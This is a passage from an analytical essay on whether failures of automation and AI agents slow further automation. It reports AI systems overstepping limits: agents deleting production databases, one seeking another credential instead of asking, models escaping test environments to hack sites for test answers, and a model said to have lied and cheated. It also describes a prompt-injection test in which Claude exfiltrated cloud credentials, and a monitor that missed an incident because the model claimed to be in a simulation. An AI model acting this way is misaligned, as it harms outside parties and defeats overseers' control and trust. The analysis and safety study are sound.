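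The figure rose steadily rather than jumping with each new model release, so Anthropic concluded that, as well as the models improving, users were probably learning to trust the agent with more ambitious work. The figure then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggested two reasons. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which brought in many newcomers, and people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

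The DynamoDB outage and both of Cloudflare's late-2025 outages happened while the longest turns were getting longer. Ordinary automation caused those outages, though, so they gave programmers little reason to distrust a coding agent. The Replit deletion is more relevant, but it happened two months before the turn measurements began. The Financial Times reported the Cost Explorer outage two days after Anthropic published the study, so its report could not have affected the measurements.

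Anthropic also measured how often Claude Code users let the agent act without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so these users had chosen to turn the requests off.

Anthropic interprets the difference as growing trust. But people who dislike an independent agent may stop using it before their 750th session. The remaining users would then be more trusting on average even if nobody had changed their mind. Anthropic could separate the two explanations by following the same people over time.

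Rapid growth also makes averages misleading. Suppose half of all sessions come from experienced users, who approve everything automatically in 40% of their sessions, and half from new users, who do so in 20%. The overall rate is 30%. If the number of sessions then doubles and all the added sessions come from new users, the rate drops to 25%, although nobody has become more cautious. If this happened after an outage, the drop could easily look like a reaction to it.

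Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, by watching it instead of approving each step. Watching can catch a repair that slowly goes off course, but it wouldn't have saved the PocketOS database, which an agent deleted in nine seconds.

The agent also stops on its own, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 12% of its stops were to request missing credentials or access, whereas the PocketOS agent looked for another credential instead of asking.

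Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own employees went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while their agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They evidently gave the agent more freedom even though the Replit deletion had happened just before this period. They are unusual users, however, since their company makes the product.

Anthropic examined a random sample of 998,481 actions, such as running a command or sending a message, taken by agents that other companies built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and about 8,000 (0.8%) appeared irreversible. People were involved less often in the most complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest (87%), partly because approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many. Claude classified the actions without access to any review in customers' other systems, so the true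 share with human involvement may be higher. The sample covers a single period, so it can't show a trend.

A later analysis by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. By then users averaged 20 hours a week with the tool, and the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

These newer figures measure use, not autonomy, since someone could use an agent for 20 hours a week and approve every command. But growth in use can increase the total amount of unapproved work even when operators become more cautious. If agents do twice as much work while the unapproved share falls from 40% to 30%, the amount of unapproved work still grows by half. A company could then truthfully report that a larger share of its agents' work needs approval, even though the agents do more work without it.

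### Which actions need approval by default

Claude Code's default settings have loosened since its launch. Users grew tired of its permission requests within weeks, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The company then added a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can change files in the project folder but can't reach the network by default. This cut permission requests by 84%. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default, so a second AI model now makes most of the remaining decisions.

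The sandbox reduces both what the agent can do and how closely the user supervises it. An agent that can't reach the network can't send a deletion request to a hosting company, so the user has less reason to read every command. The agent therefore does more without approval, which counts as more autonomy under the definition of slowing used for the earlier cases. The sandbox is also a guardrail because it reduces the damage each unapproved action can do.

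The exchange works only if the boundary keeps dangerous powers out of reach. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that hid, among ordinary setup steps, an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A model that checks whether an action matches the user's request has little basis for blocking this, since the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment, such as blocking the outgoing message, would reliably have stopped the attack.

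Anthropic chose stricter boundaries for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, because it didn't expect most users to understand the commands they would be approving. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user selects. One setting lets the agent read and change files but not delete them. Such a setting might not have prevented Gupta's loss with Gemini CLI, because that agent overwrote his files with other files.

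Other features are designed for unattended work. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists scheduled tasks, background sessions and teams of agents in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the most autonomous arrangement, a coordinating program continuously hands tasks from a backlog to agents, and a person steps in only when something fails. The existence of these features does not show how many customers use them or whether the agents can reach production systems.

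Anthropic's sample of agent actions gives some idea of how agents worked on live systems in early 2026. Claude rated groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Automated system health checks scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while deploying fixes to live web applications scored 4.8 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk. Agents therefore monitored systems largely on their own but made changes under closer direction.

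This difference makes sense because a mistaken diagnosis does no harm until someone acts on it. An agent can also make its first mistake worse by taking further actions based on it, as Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about AI systems that respond to incidents, said in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). Much simpler automation did this in the DynamoDB outage, when load balancers kept removing healthy equipment because of misleading health checks.

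Products that repair live systems differ in whether they wait for approval. By default, Kiro requests approval before acting, and in Railway's example a background agent leaves its change for colleagues to accept. Replit's monitoring agent deploys its fix and reports it afterward.

### AI agents inside Anthropic's own systems

Anthropic also runs large online services, and it has given Claude more power over them. In May 2026 it wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access was now routine. The Replit, DynamoDB, Cost Explorer and PocketOS failures happened during that year. Anthropic's reasons were that its developers were more productive and that restricting agents meant forgoing more benefit as they learned to do the work of a person or a team.

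An agent may have enough access to take down a service but still need approval to use that access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes some of the controls on the company's internal agents. The most autonomous ones run in sandboxes or under auto mode's classifiers, and software reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. The controls described for these agents are mostly automatic, though people may also review some of the code changes.

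Anthropic reduced other kinds of access at the same time. In April 2026 it began a company-wide security effort, partly because its use of autonomous agents had outgrown its older methods of monitoring and controlling access. It cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to customer data or to the files that make up its models, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless someone allows it. An agent at Anthropic may therefore be less free to contact the outside world than it was in 2025, even though it may be freer to change an internal service.

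Anthropic also uses AI for some of its security work. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic checked whether its own models had done anything similar. It used AI to help search about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models wrote and did) and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth incident among them in August.

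The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A fully human review of the 9.2 million was unrealistic because it would have taken about 770,000 hours at five minutes each.

Anthropic's tests of its monitoring show why it can't rely on AI reviewers alone. One set of monitors reviewed the model's reasoning afterward and would have missed the worst incident, because the model had written that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated this as true. Auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of the three main incidents. New monitors that check actions as they happen caught these behaviors reliably.

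### Restrictions in 2026 and how long they lasted

AI developers placed more limits on their models during the summer and autumn of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to find the answers to a test. TechTarget reported that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had comparable incidents of varying severity.

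In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise because they had the same name, then downloaded the company's user data and deleted records. Like the Cost Explorer outage, all four incidents required two failures. An outside testing partner had mistakenly left internet access open, and the model then did something harmful with it.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, the day it began reviewing the transcripts. It also paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. Before resuming, the company built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to turn off internet access by default, confirm it is off before each evaluation and tell the model exactly what it may access.

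Anthropic had imposed a different freeze in April, before these incidents came to light. It was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, and some rewarded the model for cheating. For about a month, it allowed no changes to its training tasks while engineers rebuilt the system behind them. They found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. Automated monitors had flagged some of the flawed tasks, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed those flags as false alarms, so human review didn't always make the process safer.

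In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world effects. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the company had cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This appears to be a wider restriction than the August rules, which covered only cybersecurity evaluations.

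OpenAI's main restriction was to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, a model customers were expecting. The company confirmed on September 28 that it wouldn't release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. It was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so it would probably have done more unapproved work.

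| Restriction | When it began | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks | April 2026 | The freeze lasted about a month |
| Anthropic paused its internal cybersecurity evaluations | July 23, 2026 | They were running again by August 31 |
| Anthropic paused outside testers' cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | July 2026 | They had resumed by August 31 under new rules |
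| Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning | Summer 2026 | Most of it resumed after several weeks, but some tasks were still paused on August 31 |
| OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Anthropic cut live web access for internal evaluations | October 2026 | The restriction was about two months old in early December |

Anthropic's pauses resemble AWS's response to the DynamoDB outage. Both companies stopped something, added protection and restarted it, which counts as a repair. The new rules for testers may last longer, but they limit where a model can act during a test and don't require a person to approve each action. The October restriction could be a lasting cut in scope, because a model without web access can't submit a real form however the test goes, but it is too recent to judge.

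OpenAI permanently cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, but the resulting delay for customers was probably short. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). The standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet could cause a more lasting delay. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. If they delay every future model by a few weeks, customers will always get more capable agents a few weeks later.

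That is the strongest evidence of slowing among these restrictions, but it concerns how soon new models appear. In the meantime, an operator can give an older model complete control of a live system. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported at the end of the summer that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed or paused some work but that "neither is stopping."

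Anthropic also reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to product work, and most had done so by early summer. Unlike a promise in a post-mortem, the change immediately delayed products. However, it was meant to be temporary, and most of the work began before the July incidents came to light.

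### Incident counts and surveys

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* presents 188 cases in which AI agents caused harm without an attacker. Cyera sells security software, including a product for controlling agents, so it benefits if customers find the number alarming. The total is best read as a vendor's selection of cases. It shows that the problem isn't limited to a few famous deletions, but it can't show how common such damage is or whether it is becoming more frequent.

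Calculating the rate of damage requires both a count of cases and a measure of how much work agents did over the same period. If the number of cases rises by half in a year while agents do twice as much work, the rate has fallen by a quarter. The count also depends on publicity. After a widely reported deletion, other victims may be more willing to describe their own, and journalists may be more likely to write about them.

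Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four serious incidents. Dividing by all 481 million understates the risk, because most of the transcripts came from models with no route to the internet, which could not have attacked an outside company. The useful rate would divide the incidents by the number of runs in which the internet was open by mistake and the task called for an attack.

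Surveys could fill some of these gaps, but people may overestimate how closely they supervise. Nearly half of the practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* believed they read permission requests carefully, yet few of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous one. These were different people in different circumstances, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone answered wrongly, but it is a reason for surveys to ask about specific events instead of habits.

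A useful survey might ask engineers what change an agent last made to production, who approved it and when, and whether the same change would have needed approval a year earlier. The sponsor should publish the sample size and how it found the participants, because a company that sells approval software stands to gain from finding that managers want more approval.

### Growth after an outage is not proof of no effect

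Most of the usage data show greater reliance on automation, with longer runs, fewer interventions at Anthropic and more hours of use. The failures may still have had an effect, but these data can't measure it because they don't show what would have happened without the failures.

A company's records alone can't show whether an outage affected how many changes its agents make without approval, because they don't show what the number would have been without the outage. Suppose the agents make 1,000 such changes a week before an outage and 2,000 a week a year later. If the number would otherwise have reached 3,000, the outage reduced it by a third, even though the number doubled over the year. If it would have reached 2,000 anyway, the outage had no effect.

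A hidden effect of this kind is possible. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of tasks that take a person nearly five hours. At the time of Anthropic's study, 99.9% of Claude Code turns lasted less than about 42 minutes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR measures how long a task would take a person, and an agent may finish it much faster. Still, Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than users allowed them. Fear of another deletion might be one reason, but cost could be another, and many users have short tasks.

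Measurements taken years apart can also miss a delay. Meta's figures for fully automated deployment, for example, come from 2018 and 2023. If the 2021 outage had delayed automation by six months, Meta could still have reached the same level by 2023. Monthly figures would show whether growth flattened after the outage and for how long.

One remedy is to compare a company that had an outage with similar companies that didn't. Suppose the share of production changes made without approval rises from 20% to 30% at the first company and from 20% to 40% at the others. The outage is estimated to have left the first company's share 10 percentage points lower than it would have been. This assumes that without the outage, the share would have risen as much at the first company as at the others. Researchers can partly check this by comparing the companies' trends in the years before the outage.

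A harder problem is that famous outages can also affect the comparison companies. After CrowdStrike's failure, Microsoft required about a hundred security vendors to release updates gradually, including many that had never had such an outage. If the comparison companies also become more cautious, their figures grow more slowly too, and the estimate understates the outage's effect. In the example, if the other companies would have reached 45% without the news, the outage actually lowered the first company's figure by 15 points.

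Comparing systems within a single company avoids some of these difficulties. Amazon's 90-day controls covered about 335 systems in its retail business but not others, so Amazon could compare the share of changes released without review in both groups before, during and after that period. If the share for the covered systems returned to its earlier level over the summer, the controls were only a pause. A lasting gap between the groups would be good evidence of slowing. Amazon chose the most important systems for the controls, so the fairest comparison would be with systems that narrowly missed the list.

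Anthropic could run a similar test with its own records by comparing how often people who used Claude Code throughout the spring of 2026 approved everything automatically in the weeks before and after the PocketOS deletion became news. Following the same people would keep new users from affecting the result. A drop that disappeared within a month would suggest that the news made users more cautious only briefly. The test would have to avoid periods when the product changed, such as August 2026, when auto mode became the default.

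A broader study would need records from many companies showing, for each change, whether it reached production, whether a person or an agent made it, and whether anyone approved it first. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* already covers part of this by linking records of how long Claude Code works between human inputs with GitHub data on what teams produce. Adding outage dates and the approval settings in force would let researchers see whether teams gave agents less freedom after their own outages.

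Even those records would leave out automation that never reached production. If a company shelves an agent after reading about a deletion at another company, the agent makes no changes to count. Researchers would also need the proposals that managers rejected or postponed, and the reasons they gave at the time.

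## Theories of why failures do or do not slow automation

Usage data can't show how much autonomy operators would have granted if the failures had never happened. Theories of accidents and automation help because each gives a reason to expect that operators will or won't slow automation after a failure, and the earlier cases can support or contradict it.

### Bainbridge on lost skills

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the rest, mainly rare emergencies. But operators who only watch a machine lose the skill to take over from it, and they lack a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to build up this picture, which nobody has time to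 do in an emergency.

Watching an automated system is difficult too. Even a highly motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person can't check those decisions as they happen. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a post on a software blog, applies Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents. The approval fatigue among Anthropic's paid testers fits that argument well.

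If Bainbridge is right, a company that automated a task years ago should respond to a failure with better alarms and more training, because its staff can no longer do the work by hand. Several operators did this. Meta made recovery drills mandatory, and Google's London team now practices starting the generators by hand twice a shift. Bainbridge had similarly suggested a short period of manual control in every shift.

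Lost skill explains slow recoveries better than it explains why operators keep their automation. Cloudflare's staff had removed customers' prefixes by hand until shortly before the clean-up program failed, so they still knew how, but the company reported no plan to return to manual removal.

Bainbridge knew of one plant where operators switched the process back to manual on night shifts unless managers were present. She connected this to how much workers value skill, since monitoring is boring and gives them no chance to practice. Experienced users of Claude Code, by contrast, approve everything automatically more often than beginners do. They may feel less need to take back control because they can choose how closely to supervise.

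*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that the problems Bainbridge described persisted even though technology had become faster and more reliable. It added a problem from cloud computing, where cheap resources can lead developers to bypass company procedures and build less dependable systems.

### Perrow on added safety devices

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will eventually have an accident that nobody could foresee or prevent. He developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines an interactively complex system as one whose parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand, and a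 tightly coupled system as one in which a change in one part rapidly affects many others.

Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact, and they encourage people to take more risks. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a US health agency's summary, Perrow thought a major accident in such a system became more probable over time "regardless of steps taken to increase safety". He concluded that society shouldn't build these systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

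On this theory, guardrails would be expected to cause failures of their own, and many did. DynamoDB's spare Enactors and rollback record helped cause or prolong its outage. OpenAI's outage began with a service meant to improve reliability.

Sinn describes a similar problem with out-of-band networks in *How to Not Cut Off The Branch You're Sitting On*, an article about the Facebook outage. A backup network for a few hundred devices can be simple, but one for a very large fleet needs its own routing and becomes almost as complex as the main network. Even so, companies often build it from old equipment and monitor it less. Sinn recommends blocking any change to a device unless the backup route to it works. That rule would make the backup more useful, but a fault in the backup could then stop an urgent repair.

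The public record probably exaggerates how often guardrails cause harm, since it leaves out most of the failures they prevent.

Perrow's classification also doesn't always match accident rates. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that he rated aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, though airliners rarely crash, and placed mining relatively low, though it is dangerous. Perrow himself acknowledged that he might have inferred the coupling from the accident record, which would make the theory partly circular.

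The software cases allow a fairer test, because some companies had both a loosely coupled and a tightly coupled way of making changes before their outages. CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and Google Cloud all released new software in stages but sent certain data or settings everywhere almost at once. Changes sent the fast way triggered CrowdStrike's 2024 outage, Google Cloud's June 2025 outage and both of Cloudflare's late-2025 outages. This supports Perrow's point about coupling, but the fast route may also carry far more changes. CrowdStrike sent out about 4,000 content updates a year and only about ten software versions. A single content update may therefore have been no more likely than a software version to contain a fault, but a faulty one reached every customer.

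Leveson and colleagues accept that backups and extra safety devices have limits, but say Perrow overlooked other methods, such as loosening the coupling between parts. Staged releases and AWS's cells both loosen coupling and leave the automation running. But loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, which tempts operators to reconnect the parts. Meta reconnected the eight planes of its backbone when it added software that shifts traffic among them.

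### The reply from high-reliability research

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers answered Perrow by studying organizations that did dangerous work with few accidents, including US air traffic control and two aircraft carriers. They credited technical expertise, constant attention to small problems and a habit of learning from mistakes. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), wrote that they believed well-managed organizations "can compensate for well-known human frailties". An operator that shares this belief has no need to slow automation after an outage, provided it learns from the failure.

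Meta's years of drills are the best example among the cases, since they helped its engineers restart the data centers gradually in 2021 without another systemwide failure. AWS's record is less encouraging, because it was still adding rate limits eight years after the S3 outage.

Dulac and colleagues doubt that the lessons apply to more complex systems. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers kept it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and plenty of space between aircraft. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier can also delay flights in bad weather. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". DynamoDB's engineers didn't know that an Enactor could fall so far behind, and Meta's systems change too often for anyone to know them that well.

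Roberts proposed calling an organization highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but didn't. CrowdStrike would have met that standard the day before its outage, after perhaps 40,000 updates in a decade without a comparable failure.

### The scale argument

Operators often say that their services are too large to run by hand, so the only practical response to faulty automation is to improve it. DynamoDB alone needs hundreds of thousands of DNS records.

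The argument depends on how often the records change. Suppose a service has 200,000 records and a person needs two minutes to update each one. If every record changes once a day, the work takes about 6,700 hours a day, or more than 800 eight-hour shifts. If each changes once a month, 28 shifts a day are enough. A large company could afford that many staff, but they still couldn't remove a broken machine from service within seconds.

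DynamoDB ran for days with its DNS automation off, so the scale argument is weaker for systems that can safely go unchanged for a while. It is much stronger for a service like Facebook's backbone, where traffic and equipment change constantly.

Running a service by hand is also different from approving what software does. A DynamoDB plan covers hundreds of load balancers, so a reviewer could approve one plan instead of hundreds of changes. If the software wrote a plan every minute in each of AWS's 39 Regions, reviewers would face about 56,000 a day. One plan an hour would reduce that to 936 a day, which four people could review at two minutes per plan. Hourly plans are plausible because Howard, the DynamoDB engineer, said most updates could wait for hours.

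Approving the plans wouldn't have prevented the AWS outage, because the plans were correct. Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* (2025) reported that AWS was "building in manual reviews", though Howard mentioned none in his later talk. Reviewing the Enactors' code would be more useful than reviewing their plans.

Scale explains much less about the other cases. CrowdStrike's 10 to 12 updates a day are few enough for a person to approve each one. A small company like PocketOS might delete a production database once a year, so asking the owner first would take almost no time. If operators leave people out of such decisions, they must have a reason other than scale.

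### The institutional argument

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, expect institutions to slow the use of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organizations take much longer to adopt a technology than researchers do to improve it. Their later essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many limits on AI lie outside the system itself, so a better model can't remove them. In medicine, for example, malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation discourage doctors from handing their decisions to a chatbot.

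They restated the argument with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, when they announced a research organization called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but say that human and organizational change will do more to set the pace of its effects. They want institutions to change. They criticize resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and argue that finding a bottleneck should be the start of an analysis.

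The argument in these essays implies that failures should delay automation most where a regulator can withdraw permission or a victim can sue, and least where neither is likely. None of the essays contains a prediction about cloud outages specifically.

Self-driving cars support the theory that failures slow automation. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that in 2016 someone asked Christopher Hart, a US transport-safety official, whether the first fatal crash might end the whole enterprise. Hart didn't know that a driver using Tesla's Autopilot had already died seven weeks earlier. The enterprise survived but slowed. *Driving across the uncanny valley* (2020), a blog post whose author had predicted faster progress, cites a report that blamed missed deadlines mostly on a few widely publicized deaths. By then, General Motors was still asking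 regulators to allow up to 2,500 cars with no steering wheel or pedals.

The cases from online services mostly support the second half. Replit needed no license to let its agent deploy software, and it did so 15 months after the deletion. Anthropic went from refusing its agents dangerous access to routinely granting it in about a year. Outside bodies changed practice where they had power. Microsoft's rules for security vendors worked much as a regulator's might have, but they didn't require a person to approve each update.

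Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that software companies adopt AI unusually early and that hospitals and banks will be more careful. Even *AI is not normal technology*, a critical response to their essay, grants that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields. But under this defense, their theory predicts little slowing among the companies that run the largest online services.

Institutions also don't slow attackers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. This puts pressure on defenders to move quickly too, which is essentially CrowdStrike's argument for sending frequent updates. Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Tested backups and Railway's undo period fit that description, and neither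 reduces how much an agent does without approval.

### The competition argument

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a rule requiring a person to approve every AI decision can fail, because either the reviews become a formality or a less safe competitor wins. *AI Accidents*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applies this reasoning much more widely, arguing that powerful incentives will probably make AI pervasive even though AI systems are fragile.

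*AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, illustrates the argument. In one of its two endings, an American company keeps using an AI system despite evidence that the system is working against the company, because a Chinese rival is only months behind.

The reasoning resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose each of two companies would save $4 million in expected accident costs by pausing, but would lose $10 million in sales to the other if it paused alone. Both would gain from a joint pause. But if one pauses, the other gains more by continuing and taking the $10 million in sales than by pausing too and saving $4 million. Without someone to enforce the pause, both continue.

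If this view is right, companies will prefer a joint pause to a unilateral one and keep any pause of their own short. The first part fits the events of September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies together called for a pause in development, according to Reuters' *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026). But OpenAI also paused training of its latest model on its own after an agent got around network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot, according to *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报. OpenAI also canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, though it released a successor in November.

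Competition doesn't prevent every unilateral pause, but it may limit how long one lasts. It matters less when a pause does little harm to the business, as with DynamoDB's DNS automation. A company that stopped offering coding agents for a year, however, would lose customers to its rivals.

The cases give only indirect evidence of why companies automate. Replit advertised greater autonomy, which suggests that it saw autonomy as a way to compete. Meta's engineers gave a shortage of network capacity as a reason for automating traffic on the backbone, and that reason would apply even to a company with no rivals.

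### Who pays for an outage

An operator may also keep risky automation because other people pay for its failures. Let *R* be the expected yearly loss that slowing down would prevent, *s* the share of that loss the operator pays, and *B* what slowing down would cost the operator each year. If the operator considers only its own finances, it will slow down when *s* × *R* exceeds *B*.

Suppose slowing automation would prevent $10 million in expected losses and cost the operator $4 million. Customers and the operator together would be $6 million better off. But an operator that pays only 10% of the losses would spend $4 million to save $1 million, so it doesn't slow down. It would need to pay more than 40% of the losses before slowing down made financial sense.

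CrowdStrike's outage cost its customers billions of dollars, which shows how large their share can be. Customers can leave an operator after a failure, which raises *s*. But moving thousands of computers to another security product, or a large business to another cloud, is slow and expensive, so many will stay after a single failure. Liability would raise *s* more directly, which is one way Narayanan and Kapoor's institutions could work. A contract that limits compensation to part of a customer's fees would keep *s* low.

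Amazon may respond more strictly to failures when it loses the sales itself. It imposed 90 days of extra reviews when its own store lost orders in March 2026, but paused the DNS automation for at most eight days after the DynamoDB outage, which hit many other companies. But the store had also had four severe incidents in one week, which may call for broader controls than one bug with a known cause.

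Other cases suggest that an operator that bears all the losses from a failure won't necessarily slow its automation. Facebook lost advertising income in 2021 and later put more of its network under automatic control. Grigorev, who lost his own site's database, responded by adding backups and deletion protection.

Suppose the operator in the example pays all the losses, and a guardrail costing $1 million would prevent $8 million of the $10 million. The guardrail leaves the operator $7 million better off, compared with $6 million from slowing down. Once it is in place, only $2 million in expected losses remains, which doesn't justify spending $4 million to slow down as well. Making operators pay for losses gives them a reason to prevent outages, but they will choose the cheapest method, which is often a guardrail.

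This calculation fails if the operator overestimates the guardrail. If it prevents only $2 million in losses instead of the expected $8 million, slowing down would have been the better choice. CrowdStrike and Facebook each discovered that a checker they trusted was faulty only after it let through a change that caused an outage.

### Whether a large accident would bring a lasting halt

Most of the outages caused inconvenience and financial loss, and a deadlier accident might provoke a stronger reaction. *AI Executives Believe a Serious 'Incident' Is 'Inevitable'* (Moran, 2026) reports that AI leaders consider a major incident inevitable but are urging cautious progress rather than a halt.

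Public alarm about AI hasn't lasted so far. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) counts roughly one wave a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. The September 2026 wave followed OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher. That same month, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins in AI "wins". *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (August, 2026) accepts that slowing the race may be impossible and looks for forms of oversight that don't need the industry's permission.

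Nuclear power is the main precedent for a lasting slowdown. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that its safety problems affected people nearby and caused a backlash that severely limited it in many countries. Governments could refuse to license a plant, and utilities could burn coal or gas instead. Self-driving cars were in a similar position, because officials controlled access to the roads and people could still drive themselves.

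Large online services have no comparable substitute for their basic automation. Governments don't license DNS updates, and there is no reserve of engineers to make them by hand. Even a terrible outage would therefore be unlikely to end this automation, though it could lead governments to require staged rollouts or independent backups.

Coding agents are easier to stop because many programmers can still do the work themselves, but that may not last. Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have. If programmers stop practicing the work they give to agents, a halt that would be expensive but feasible today could become impractical within a generation.
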